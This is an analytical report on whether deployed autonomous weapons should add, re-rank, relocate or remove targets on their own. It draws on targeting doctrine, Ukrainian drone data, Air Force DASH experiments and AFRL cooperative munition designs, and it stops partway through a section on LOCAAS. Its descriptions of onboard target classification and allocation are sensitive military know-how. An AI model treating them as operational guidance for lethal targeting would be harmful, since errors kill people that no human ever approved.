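# Letting deployed autonomous weapons update their own target lists: speed and human control

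## What a target list is and who decides what goes on it

A target list is the set of objects or people that a force has approved for attack, usually with priorities and restrictions attached. Analysts propose entries, lawyers check them, and a commander accepts or refuses each one. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Some militaries and authors want these weapons to revise the list themselves after launch, because asking a human takes time and an enemy can jam the radio.

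Suppose a force sends a weapon against three mobile missile launchers that a commander approved as targets the day before. Jamming cuts the radio link on the way. Near the second launcher, the weapon's sensors detect a fourth of the same model, which is not on the list. This launcher may fire or drive off within minutes. Whether the weapon may attack it depends largely on whether the commander approved three particular vehicles or any launcher of that model in the area. It also depends on who normally has the authority to widen the first kind of approval into the second.

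### Weapons, profiles and protected objects

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows the US Department of Defense. States have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the US one depends on the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) explains that a human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a human activates it. A missile that homes on one of the three approved launchers is therefore semi-autonomous. If its software can also send it after the fourth, it is autonomous,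 even though its airframe and warhead are the same.

The weapon needs a target profile to recognise anything. The profile is a description, such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank, which the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, says American autonomous weapons carry a library of approved signatures. If an object matches nothing in the library, the weapon does not attack.

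After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a weapon close to the one in the example, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to hunt ballistic missile launchers whose crews fired and then moved. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because, Work reports, officials thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link to an operator could have addressed this concern, but it would have added cost and a new point of weakness.

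A profile describes a type of object, whereas an entry on a target list can name a particular object. A weapon that carries only a launcher's profile cannot distinguish the third approved launcher from the fourth, an unapproved vehicle of the same model, unless a position, a time or an unbroken sensor track ties the entry to the approved vehicle.

Militaries also keep a no-strike list of objects that a force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US doctrine on targeting, does not class this as a target list, because nothing on it is a target. Entries can be based on international law or on a force's own rules of engagement. Germany entered a formal reservation on this point to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), stating that an attack on a listed object does not always break the law,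 because policy alone may put an object on the list. Anyone who wants to change an entry therefore has to know why it is there. An object that is not on the no-strike list is not thereby approved as a target. The fourth launcher is on neither list, and nobody has yet made a decision about it.

### How a target gets onto the list

The targeting process is the staff procedure by which a military turns a commander's aims into approved targets, attacks them and assesses the result. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) is the best public description of it. Ekelhof, a legal scholar, sat in on targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. She describes NATO's version, which has six phases. The American version also has six and differs mostly in vocabulary.

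The process begins with aims set above the military. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, issues political objectives, constraints and broad sets of permissible targets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns these into military objectives and adds guidance, including limits on harm to civilians.

Analysts then look for things whose loss would serve those objectives, and they study the enemy's systems as a whole before nominating individual targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff break a ballistic missile force down into launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and the roads that connect them. Choosing which parts to attack can be difficult. Ekelhof gives the case of an oil refinery, where a strike at the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and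 wrecks a plant the attacker may later have to pay for. Finding a better point requires someone who knows refineries, and she found that this kind of analysis can take many months.

Once analysts have nominated an object and opened a file on it, intelligence staff vet it by checking that the information is right and that the object does for the enemy what the file claims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on how to develop targets, includes a sample file for a network router at an invented missile unit. In it, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, concurs but points out that a patch of ground marked "Unidentified Area" is a recreation area, which the file should count among the risks to civilians. The agencies' votes do not bind the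 commander. Ekelhof describes vetting as something every target needs before nomination for attack, while US doctrine makes it optional and reserves it for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else or that may also serve civilians.

The next step, which both doctrines call validation, includes legal review. Staff, advised by a military lawyer, ask whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if it were not attacked. In the US system, a target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on attacking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

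A target's place on the joint target list is not yet an order to attack it. The land, air, sea and special operations commands propose the targets they want acted on in the coming period, and a board discusses them with the commander and legal and political advisers present. According to Ekelhof, the commander then approves each target, rejects it or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. The resulting ranked list often has more targets than the force can attack, so US planners draw a cut line to show how far down the list they expect to get.

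Assignment means matching each target with a weapon or other means and handing the target to a command. Specialists estimate the likely damage to civilians and their property, and the commander weighs that damage against the military advantage. In the United States, targets whose expected harm exceeds a set threshold go up to the secretary of defense or the president. A unit receives an order only after these steps, then plans its mission and attacks. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the attack had its intended effect and whether it was lawful, and their findings feed into the start of the next cycle.

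Ekelhof concludes from this that most of what an outsider would call "selecting a target" happens at desks before a weapon is launched, and that people in the debate about autonomous weapons miss it if they look only at the weapon. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. She does not vouch for the figure but accepts the general point. Her account is persuasive for planned attacks by Western forces. But she leaves out self-defence, and she says that autonomy raises separate issues, which she does not take up, in fast, unplanned targeting such as the case of the fourth launcher.

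### Planned and dynamic targeting

Planned targeting, called "deliberate" in doctrine, handles targets that a staff knows about early enough to take through the full cycle. Dynamic targeting handles targets that a force finds too late, or that move too fast, for that cycle. It usually concerns the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating planned targeting with fixed objects and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most things that move. The Air Force revised this doctrine in May 2026, and its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) mentions 50 changed definitions, so some of the older terms used here may have changed.

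The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort late targets into two kinds, and the fourth launcher could be either, though the weapon may be unable to distinguish them. If the launcher is already on the joint target list but planners did not pick it for today, it is an "unscheduled" target. People have already examined and validated it, and only need to decide whether to attack it now. If nobody knew of it, it is "unanticipated", and somebody has to evaluate it from the beginning.

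Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect an object, establish what and where it is, and follow it. In the target step, staff do a shortened version of the work that the planned cycle does over days. They validate the object against the commander's guidance, the law and the no-strike list, resolve any restrictions, estimate harm to civilians, choose a means of attack and obtain a decision. The file may contain less information than one for a planned attack, but it must contain enough to meet the operational and legal requirements. After the first step, instead of pursuing an immediate attack, staff may pass the object to the planned cycle, keep watching it, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list.

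US doctrine allows a commander to decide about a launcher before anyone has seen it. Only the joint force commander can designate "time-sensitive targets", which are dangerous or valuable enough to justify diverting forces from other tasks. Mobile ballistic missiles are the standard example because a staff usually knows they exist but not where they are. Subordinates who find a designated missile can act much faster because the hard decisions have already been made. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly recommends that Europe speed up targeting by delegating authority as well as adopting new technology, while keeping the legal safeguards in place. A commander can therefore already approve a class of targets in advance, but in established practice a person applies that approval to each vehicle.

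### Adding, re-ranking, relocating, removing

"Updating a target list" covers four different operations, and they carry different risks.

Adding puts a new object on the list, as when the weapon treats the fourth launcher as approved. Re-ranking changes the order of the targets. A weapon with one warhead and three approved targets destroys only the first, so the order determines which target is hit and what is near the strike. Some targets also have to be hit before others, such as an air-defence radar before the depot it protects. Relocating changes a target's recorded position. If the second launcher has moved two miles, a person or a machine must judge whether the vehicle at the new position is the same one, and wrongly deciding that it is would in effect add a new target without anyone noticing.

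An entry might be removed from the list because the target's use has changed. Ekelhof mentions insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre but have left a week later, when local people are moving back in. A weapon that detected the change and held its fire would be acting on newer information than its commander had.

Letting a weapon remove targets from its list raises fewer problems than letting it add them. The commander's approval sets the outer limit of what the weapon may attack, and a weapon that attacks less stays within that limit. Mistaken removals are also easier to correct, because the target is still standing and a human can restore the entry, although the chance to attack may not come again. A mistaken addition can kill people about whom no human made any decision, and that cannot be undone. US policy also favours not attacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's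 summary, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended must break off or obtain further input from an operator, so it must break off if the link is down.

Holding fire can also do harm, because a launcher that survives may fire on a city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also caution commanders that removing one apparently isolated target from a target list can make the entire list ineffective, because the others were worth attacking only in combination with it. Deleting an entry from the no-strike list, by contrast, ends an object's protection and so widens what a weapon might attack.

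### Four levels of delegation

How much a force delegates to a weapon depends on which human decision the weapon's software replaces. This report sorts cases into four levels, which don't come from any military's doctrine.

| Level | What the weapon may do alone | The launcher example | What a human has still decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a listed target again | The second launcher has driven two miles since its approval. The weapon finds it and attacks. | The individual target |
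| 2 | Add new targets of an approved class | The commander approved any launcher of this model within a set area and period. The weapon attacks the fourth. | The class, the area and the period |
| 3 | Add a new class | The commander approved only launchers. The weapon attacks a truck that is bringing them missiles. | The objective |
| 4 | Set its own objectives | A commander sent the weapon to reduce missile fire on a port. It leaves the launchers and attacks air defences to prepare a wider air campaign. | The launch of the weapon |

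LOCAAS would have worked at level 2. Level 1 can still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition because a human selected the target, but it becomes level 2 whenever the weapon cannot tell the listed vehicle from an identical one. Risk also varies within a level. "Launchers of this model, in this valley, for one hour" and "military vehicles, in this province, for a week" are both level 2, but the second leaves far more of the choice of targets to the weapon.

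The commander's role is to decide which objectives to pursue, which targets serve them and what harm is acceptable. The combatant's role is to carry out attacks within the objectives and limits the commander has set. The U.S. Air Force treats targeting as a "command function", so the commander decides what goes on the list. Level 1 falls within the combatant's role, and level 4 clearly falls within the commander's. At level 3 the software picks which kinds of target serve the objective, which is also part of the commander's role as defined here. Level 2 is harder to place, because the commander has chosen the class of target but has not seen the particular launcher or what is parked beside it.

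Human crews can take on both roles too. The same Air Force doctrine requires airmen who lose contact with headquarters to make decisions based on their understanding of the commander's intent. A pilot who found the fourth launcher with a dead radio would therefore have to judge, within the rules of engagement, whether to attack it. In 2014, Heather Roff objected to giving that judgement to a machine that also does the fighting, an issue she named the "Strategic Robot Problem".

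## What is gained by not waiting for approval

A weapon that needs approval to add a launcher to its target list must send a picture to headquarters and wait for someone to study it and reply. The launcher may be gone by then, and if the enemy jams the link, the reply won't arrive. People who want weapons to update their own lists point out that people can also die because of the wait.

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) sets out the classic version of this argument. The two lawyers, then at the US Naval War College, expected the United States to stop requiring a human in every lethal decision. Remote control takes many people, with at least 55 needed to operate a single Predator drone, on an estimate they cite. It also depends on a communications link that jamming or a cyberattack can cut. And combat may become so fast that a force whose weapons must wait for approval is always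 reacting to something its enemy has already done. Mobile targets such as the launcher make all of these problems worse. Some of these arguments support more delegation than others.

### What a wait costs

The delay from waiting for approval has three parts: sending the weapon's data to a human, the human's review, and sending the order back. Call the total delay T, and the average time that targets of this kind stay in place τ. If a target is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already been there, the chance that it is still there when the order arrives is e^(−T/τ).

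If launchers stay put for ten minutes on average and approval takes 15, the chance of catching a launcher is 22 per cent. With one-minute approval, it is 90 per cent. If jamming leaves the link working only 40 per cent of the time, the 22 per cent falls to about 9 (0.4 × 0.22), and even instant approval could not raise the chance above 40 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the table, which assumes a working link.

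| Average stay (τ) | Still there after 15 minutes | Still there after 1 minute | Gain from the shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | under 0.1% | 61% | 61 points |
| 10 minutes | 22% | 90% | 68 points |
| 2 hours | 88% | 99% | 11 points |
| 1 week | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1 points |

Not waiting for approval gains almost nothing when the target is a depot or a bridge, which stays in place for years. The communications link hardly matters either, because staff can approve the attack before launch. Many of Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia seem to work this way. According to a Russian security source cited by the state news agency Tass (in Janes, 2026), most of the drones fly pre-programmed routes to their targets, while operators actively control some that go after high-value objectives.

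The table also shows the difference between shortening the wait and removing the human, which the debate often treats as the same thing. If launchers stay ten minutes on average, 78 in every 100 leave before a 15-minute wait ends. Cutting the wait to one minute would allow 68 of those to be attacked, with a person still approving each attack, and removing the person would add at most the other ten. The last minute of waiting makes a large difference only for targets that stay a couple of minutes. A link that fails most of the time is therefore a better argument for delegation than a slow headquarters, because no improvement at headquarters can make up for a failed link.

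The formula leaves out the drills that launcher crews follow. If a crew always left exactly ten minutes after firing, the launcher would still be there after a nine-minute wait but gone after an 11-minute one. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a sensor may still be following a launcher after it drives off. It does not account for whether the target is the right one either, so a weapon that took two seconds to destroy a lorry it had mistaken for the launcher would count as a complete success.

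### Where the minutes go

Published times cover several steps together, and none of those below shows how long approval alone takes. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. In good conditions, a strike took about 15 minutes from request to hit, including the flight. In crowded sectors, a team sometimes waited up to half an hour just for a free radio frequency.

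The US Air Force measured the staff work more closely in 2025, in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They compared battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, with software that does part of their job. DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July, covered choosing the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write their tools, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Battle managers then did the task with and without the tools.

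The software was much faster than staff, but how much faster depends on the measure. An airman quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) said the task took about ten minutes without help. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed-up at sixteen-fold. Major General Robert Claude said staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. From this, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain. That figure compares plans per second, so extra plans raise it whether or not they are wanted.

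Some of the machine plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Ohlund reported that the software made errors about as often as people did, but about 30 per cent of one company's recommendations were invalid. A single correction to the algorithm would have brought that below 10 per cent. Mistakes like choosing the infrared weapon are hard to spot, and the number of options makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Spending one second on each option from just one of the tools would take more than 100 minutes. The tools ranked their options, so nobody had to read them all, but anyone who reads only the top few is relying on the ranking.

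The most striking result came from DASH-3, in September 2025. Software tools and a group of American, Canadian and British personnel both worked out complete plans for problems such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

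Ohlund added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the guidance for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers had to add it by hand. Weather caused the failure in Claude's example of a failed plan from DASH-2, so the 97 per cent figure may overstate the software's performance.

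Even taken at face value, these results provide little evidence about weapons that revise their own lists. The software ran at a headquarters and worked out how to deal with a problem that people had set, and people made the decision. A follow-up in May 2026 had the same arrangement. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) said the team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but finished five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund described the aim as preparing better options for whichever commander has the authority to choose.

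The experiments do support shortening T. If software cut the time needed to send the picture, have a person look at it and send the order from 15 minutes to two, the chance of catching the launcher in the example would rise from 22 to 82 per cent. The weapon would need a working link, but no new authority.

### Jamming and target lock

Jajcay recorded that the drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of the team's flights. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least another 3 per cent because of interference from other drones. These figures come from one team in one sector, and commanders sometimes insisted on flying where jamming was almost certain. But they do indicate how much a bad link can lower the hit rate, which would have been around 80 per cent if every flight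 lost to jamming or interference had succeeded.

Ukrainian forces increasingly deal with this through "target lock", which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN described in August 2026, drawing on a Business Insider report. The operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software on the drone then follows the marked object from one camera image to the next and corrects the drone's course. If the link then fails, the drone continues to the object the operator chose.

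Drones can also lose their link to the operator without enemy interference. Jajcay's drones lost their signal near the ground, where hills and buildings came between them and the operator. The Hornet drone has a range of up to 200 kilometres, and Ukrainian units use it against moving supply trucks, according to the Kyiv Independent. It connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite, UNIAN reports, so the link may drop just as the drone attacks.

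*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the best-known figures on how much onboard guidance helps. It reports that success rates rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a force that succeeds one time in eight needs an average of eight drones per hit. However, they come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, not from a controlled trial. A "success" could also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Jajcay's 43 per cent without such guidance is well above the CSIS starting point, although it drops to between 20 and 30 per cent when requests the team had to refuse are counted. The improvement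 is probably real, but its size depends on the baseline.

The largest measured benefit of autonomy in this war came from target lock, which is level 1 and does not involve a weapon adding to a target list. That benefit is therefore not evidence for letting weapons add targets.

The link failed before anyone had seen the fourth launcher, so target lock cannot help there and only level 2 can. Experts interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describe a version in which an operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone searches for the target itself if contact breaks. One of them is wary of giving the drone much more autonomy, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight on its own could leave it threatening friendly troops or civilians.

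Orders also go out of date on a long flight. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that the scenario for a later DASH experiment included changes to the rules of engagement during the fight. A weapon without a link would keep applying the old rules. Jamming therefore makes level 2 more useful but also stops a commander from correcting the weapon.

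### One operator, many weapons

Requiring approval for every attack also limits how many weapons a force can use at once. Suppose that a review takes two minutes and each weapon sends a request every 20 minutes. One officer could serve ten weapons if requests arrived evenly, but in practice they bunch together and queue. With eight weapons, the officer is busy 80 per cent of the time. A standard queueing formula divides the review time by the share of time the officer is free, which gives an average of ten minutes from request to answer. Adding a second officer, so that each handles four weapons, cuts the average to just over three minutes. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why a force with thousands of drones and few trained people would worry about approvals well before its officers were fully occupied.

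CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and manufacturers both want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat, because Russia has far more people. So far, drones have not reduced the demand for personnel. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that drone warfare in Ukraine has created new jobs for pilots, electronic-warfare teams and imagery analysts.

Much of that work is flying and tracking, though, which software can take over without choosing targets. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas the basic course for Ukrainian pilots that Jajcay describes takes about five weeks. According to UNIAN, Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's work, while the operator still picks the enemy drone and orders the attack. Each attack then takes much less of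 a person's time, so one person can handle more weapons at level 1.

The staffing argument applies to level 2 when weapons find targets faster than any affordable number of people can look at them, as a large swarm over a battlefield might. In early 2025, CSIS described Ukrainian swarms as small-scale experiments, so a shortage of pilots is the more pressing problem for now.

### An opponent that does not wait

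While UK officials were considering whether humans must always choose targets, a British defence official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," as quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Schmitt and Thurnher had earlier made the same point using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model popular among military writers. The side that completes the loop faster keeps forcing the other to respond to a situation that has already changed.

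The argument is sound for missile defence, and militaries accepted it long ago. A missile may reach a ship or a town before anyone could discuss how to respond. Schmitt and Thurnher list the American Aegis and Patriot systems and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which can select and engage incoming missiles or rockets while a human watches and can intervene. In this report's terms, these systems are level 2 with a very narrow class.

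The argument from an enemy's speed is weaker for targets on the ground. How an enemy approves its own attacks does not change how long its launchers stay in the valley. Its speed matters if its crews learn to fire and leave sooner, which lowers τ, or if its weapons destroy ours while ours wait for approval. Either could happen, but a force can measure both before it decides how much to delegate. The argument also applies equally to the other side. If each side delegates because the other might, both accept the added risk of wrong attacks, possibly without either becoming faster than its enemy.

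The war in Ukraine also does not show that a force under pressure has to let its weapons choose targets. Ukraine is outnumbered and heavily jammed, but CSIS found in early 2025 that humans still made the decisions to attack. In August 2026 a Ukrainian analyst and former drone operator told Business Insider that humans were still largely in control of systems on the battlefield, although Semafor reports that some drones now choose their own targets when jamming cuts them off.

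### Other ways to save time

A force that wants faster attacks can improve the communications link, shorten the review or give its approval earlier. Only some of these options require giving the weapon more authority.

Fibre-optic control replaces the radio with a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone, so there is no signal to jam. Jajcay, who had not flown such drones but knew pilots who had, writes that the cable can snag, and may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. Jajcay adds that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that cable was scarce. Army Technology cites reports that these drones fail to hit their target as much as 80 per cent of the time. Since jamming can't explain those misses, the rate suggests that the control link is only one of several causes of failure. A cable also doesn't help a weapon that has to search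 a wide area.

Relays extend a radio link. A second drone hovering between the operator and the attack drone can pass the signal around a hill, and satellites can relay it much farther, as long as the force has access to them. In January 2026 Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its drones at scale, which extended the range of its piloted attack drones and put more Ukrainian supply routes in danger, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). On 1 February SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine, and the institute judged that Russia's attacks on supplies were already suffering.

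Software can also help a drone get through a jammed area without letting it attack anything there. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that works out its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. If it loses satellite navigation, it can go home or fly on until the signal returns. A weapon with autonomy only in navigation could photograph the fourth launcher, fly to where its radio works and request approval to attack, provided the launcher is likely to stay that long.

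In the model, if relays raised the share of time that the link works from 40 to 80 per cent and planning software cut approval to two minutes, the chance of catching the launcher would rise from 9 to about 65 per cent, with a human still approving the attack. A weapon with full authority would reach it almost every time. In this example, delegation therefore adds about 35 percentage points beyond these measures, before subtracting anything for mistakes.

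Letting junior officers approve attacks removes the time a request spends going up the chain of command. In the example, a three-minute approval by an officer near the front would catch the launcher 74 per cent of the time if the link held. But a junior officer may not have a lawyer or a specialist in civilian harm at hand, so part of the time saved may come from skipping checks. A different weapon may also be fast enough. Jajcay says that a good mortar crew can hit a target in under five minutes, and could not remember the team ever striking anything beyond mortar range. That applies to the front line, not to a launcher far behind it.

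Approving a class of targets in advance, as with time-sensitive targets in US doctrine, is the only one of these methods that can work after a complete loss of contact, but only if the weapon itself matches vehicles to the approved description, which makes the arrangement level 2. When a person does the matching, the decision is quick but still needs a link. Advance approval is therefore an alternative to delegation only when a human applies it. The strongest case for level 2 is narrow, since it requires targets that will soon move, a link that relays cannot restore, and a class that the commander was able to describe beforehand.

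Speed does little to justify Levels 3 and 4. A commander who wants to attack missile-carrying trucks as well as launchers can approve both classes before launch. Level 3 saves time only when nobody thought of the class in advance, and then nobody has worked out what destroying it would achieve or whom it might harm. Speed matters even less at Level 4 because military objectives usually hold for days or weeks. With a τ of one week, a 15-minute wait reduces the value of an update by less than 0.2 per cent.

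## How a weapon can build and revise a list after launch

A weapon that attacks the fourth launcher without contacting anyone needs software that does a shortened version of the work staff do before a commander approves a target. The software has to turn a sensor reading into a list entry, compare that entry with the others and assign a weapon to it. Researchers had worked out how to do much of this by the early 2000s, and the US military has flown versions of it in several public programmes.

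### One entry, from detection to deletion

An entry passes through seven steps, although real systems merge some of them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Human decision it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Raw sensor data | An object with a position and a time | An analyst's judgement that something deserves a closer look |
| Classify | The object's shape or signal, and the stored target profiles | A type, such as "launcher", and a probability | Intelligence staff's identification of the object |
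| Check | The type, position and time, and the existing lists | "Listed", "new" or "forbidden" | The commander's decision, with legal advice, that the force may attack this object |
| Rank | The entry, and the value that planners gave each type | A place in the order | The priorities that a board and the commander set |
| Assign | The ranked list, and each weapon's position, fuel and warhead | A task for each weapon | The matching of weapons to targets, and the order to attack |
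| Judge | Sensor data from after the strike | "Destroyed", "still working" or "unclear" | Analysts' damage assessment |
| Keep or delete | The result of the strike | An entry that stays for another attack, or disappears | The decision to attack again or stop |

Software rarely identifies an object with certainty, so designers have to decide how to handle weak matches. *Task Allocation for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Schumacher, Chandler and Rasmussen, 2002) describes a design from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in which each munition carries a two-part database. The "target set" contains objects that the software has identified with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the munitions may attack these. The "speculative set" contains weaker matches that need another look, perhaps by a different munition from a better angle. If that look raises the probability enough, the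 object moves into the target set, which can happen without a human ever seeing it.

Levels 1 and 2 differ almost entirely in what the software checks a detected object against. Suppose it identifies an object as a launcher with 95 per cent confidence, but the object matches no entry on the list. At level 1 the weapon ignores the launcher or reports it. At level 2 the software compares the launcher with the approved class, area and period, and adds it to the list if it meets all three. An outsider can't tell a weapon's level from its hardware, and a force might be able to change the level with a software setting.

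The software also has to work out whether a launcher is new or is a listed one that has moved. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a launcher that drives at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere within five miles, an area of about 79 square miles. After 20 minutes, the area is four times as large and more likely to contain another vehicle of the same model. Roads and hills reduce these figures, but the uncertainty still grows quickly. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, had the same problem. Work explains that if the missile found no ship at the expected location, it searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch.

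Software cannot rank a launcher against a fuel truck unless somebody has assigned a value to each. These values can have effects that a commander might not expect. In the AFRL design, continuing to search is at first worth as much as destroying the most valuable type of target, but this value falls as the munition uses up its flight time. A munition may therefore pass over a minor target early in the flight and attack the same one later, when only its fuel has changed. This avoids wasting munitions, but it means the threshold for attacking drops during the mission.

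When onboard software assigns targets, it can add a target to its list and attack it without a separate order. This removes the pause in which a lawyer or a commander could still object.

Misjudging the result of a strike can cause harm. If the software wrongly records a launcher as destroyed, the launcher survives to fire again. If it wrongly records a wreck as a working launcher, it may send a second warhead to a place where rescuers have gathered. As soon as the AFRL design identifies a target, it assigns one munition to attack and another to inspect the damage. More recently, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has applied AI agents to damage assessment, according to its *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors*.

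### Dividing targets among several weapons

Weapons that share a list each carry a copy and send one another any changes. Schumacher and colleagues describe a design in which every munition runs the same calculation on the same data, so they all divide the targets the same way without a leader. They repeat the calculation whenever one of them finds a target or a known target's status changes.

Weapons can also share less than this. Dunkel's master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Search Munitions*, compares munitions that don't cooperate, munitions that cooperate only in attacks, and munitions that also help one another identify objects. When munitions help with identification, a second munition can check a doubtful object, but one munition's mistake can also enter every copy of the list.

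One new entry can change the whole plan, as in this example with illustrative numbers. Weapons A, B and C share a list of three approved launchers. Planners have given ten points to any launcher that can reach a port and six to any other. The table shows each weapon's chance of destroying each launcher.

| | Launcher 1 (10 points) | Launcher 2 (6 points) | Launcher 3 (6 points) | Launcher 4 (10 points, found after launch) |
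|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 90% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Weapon B | 80% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Weapon C | 20% | 50% | 90% | 40% |

The software multiplies points by chances and looks for the plan with the highest total. Before anyone knows of launcher 4, the best plan sends A to launcher 1, B to launcher 2 and C to launcher 3, for a total of 19.8 points (9 + 5.4 + 5.4).

Weapon A then detects launcher 4. If only A changed target, the total would fall to 18.8 points, because no weapon would attack launcher 1. The best plan now sends A to launcher 4 and B to launcher 1, while C continues to launcher 3, for 21.4 points (8 + 8 + 5.4). Two weapons have changed targets, and launcher 2, which a commander individually approved, escapes because launcher 4 was added.

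The outcome depends on how many points planners chose, before launch, to give a launcher that no human had individually approved. If they had given seven points to such a launcher that would otherwise be worth ten, the new plan would score only 19, and the weapons would keep to the original plan.

The example also depends on the weapons being able to communicate. If B never receives A's message, A flies to launcher 4, leaving launcher 1 for B, but B continues to launcher 2. The total is then 18.8, which is worse than if A had never found the fourth launcher, and one of the two most valuable targets survives. The jamming that cuts weapons off from headquarters can also break the links they need to share a list.

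In a simulation of the AFRL method, eight munitions searched an area with three targets, found all three, attacked them and confirmed their destruction. In the first version, the software three times called a munition away from its search to attack a target, then sent it back before it reached the target. A small bonus for staying with an assigned target stopped this. However, Schumacher and colleagues assumed that the munitions could share target information, and they did not model wrong identifications. The simulation is therefore evidence that software can divide up a correct list, but it does not show how often the list would be correct.

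### LOCAAS

LOCAAS, the search weapon that the Pentagon tested but never fielded, began in the mid-1990s as an anti-tank munition for bombers, according to the directory entry *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*. It first flew in 1997. In December 1998 the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth almost $33 million to demonstrate a version with a small jet engine, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The weapon carried a laser radar, which measures an object's shape, and could search for about 30 minutes.

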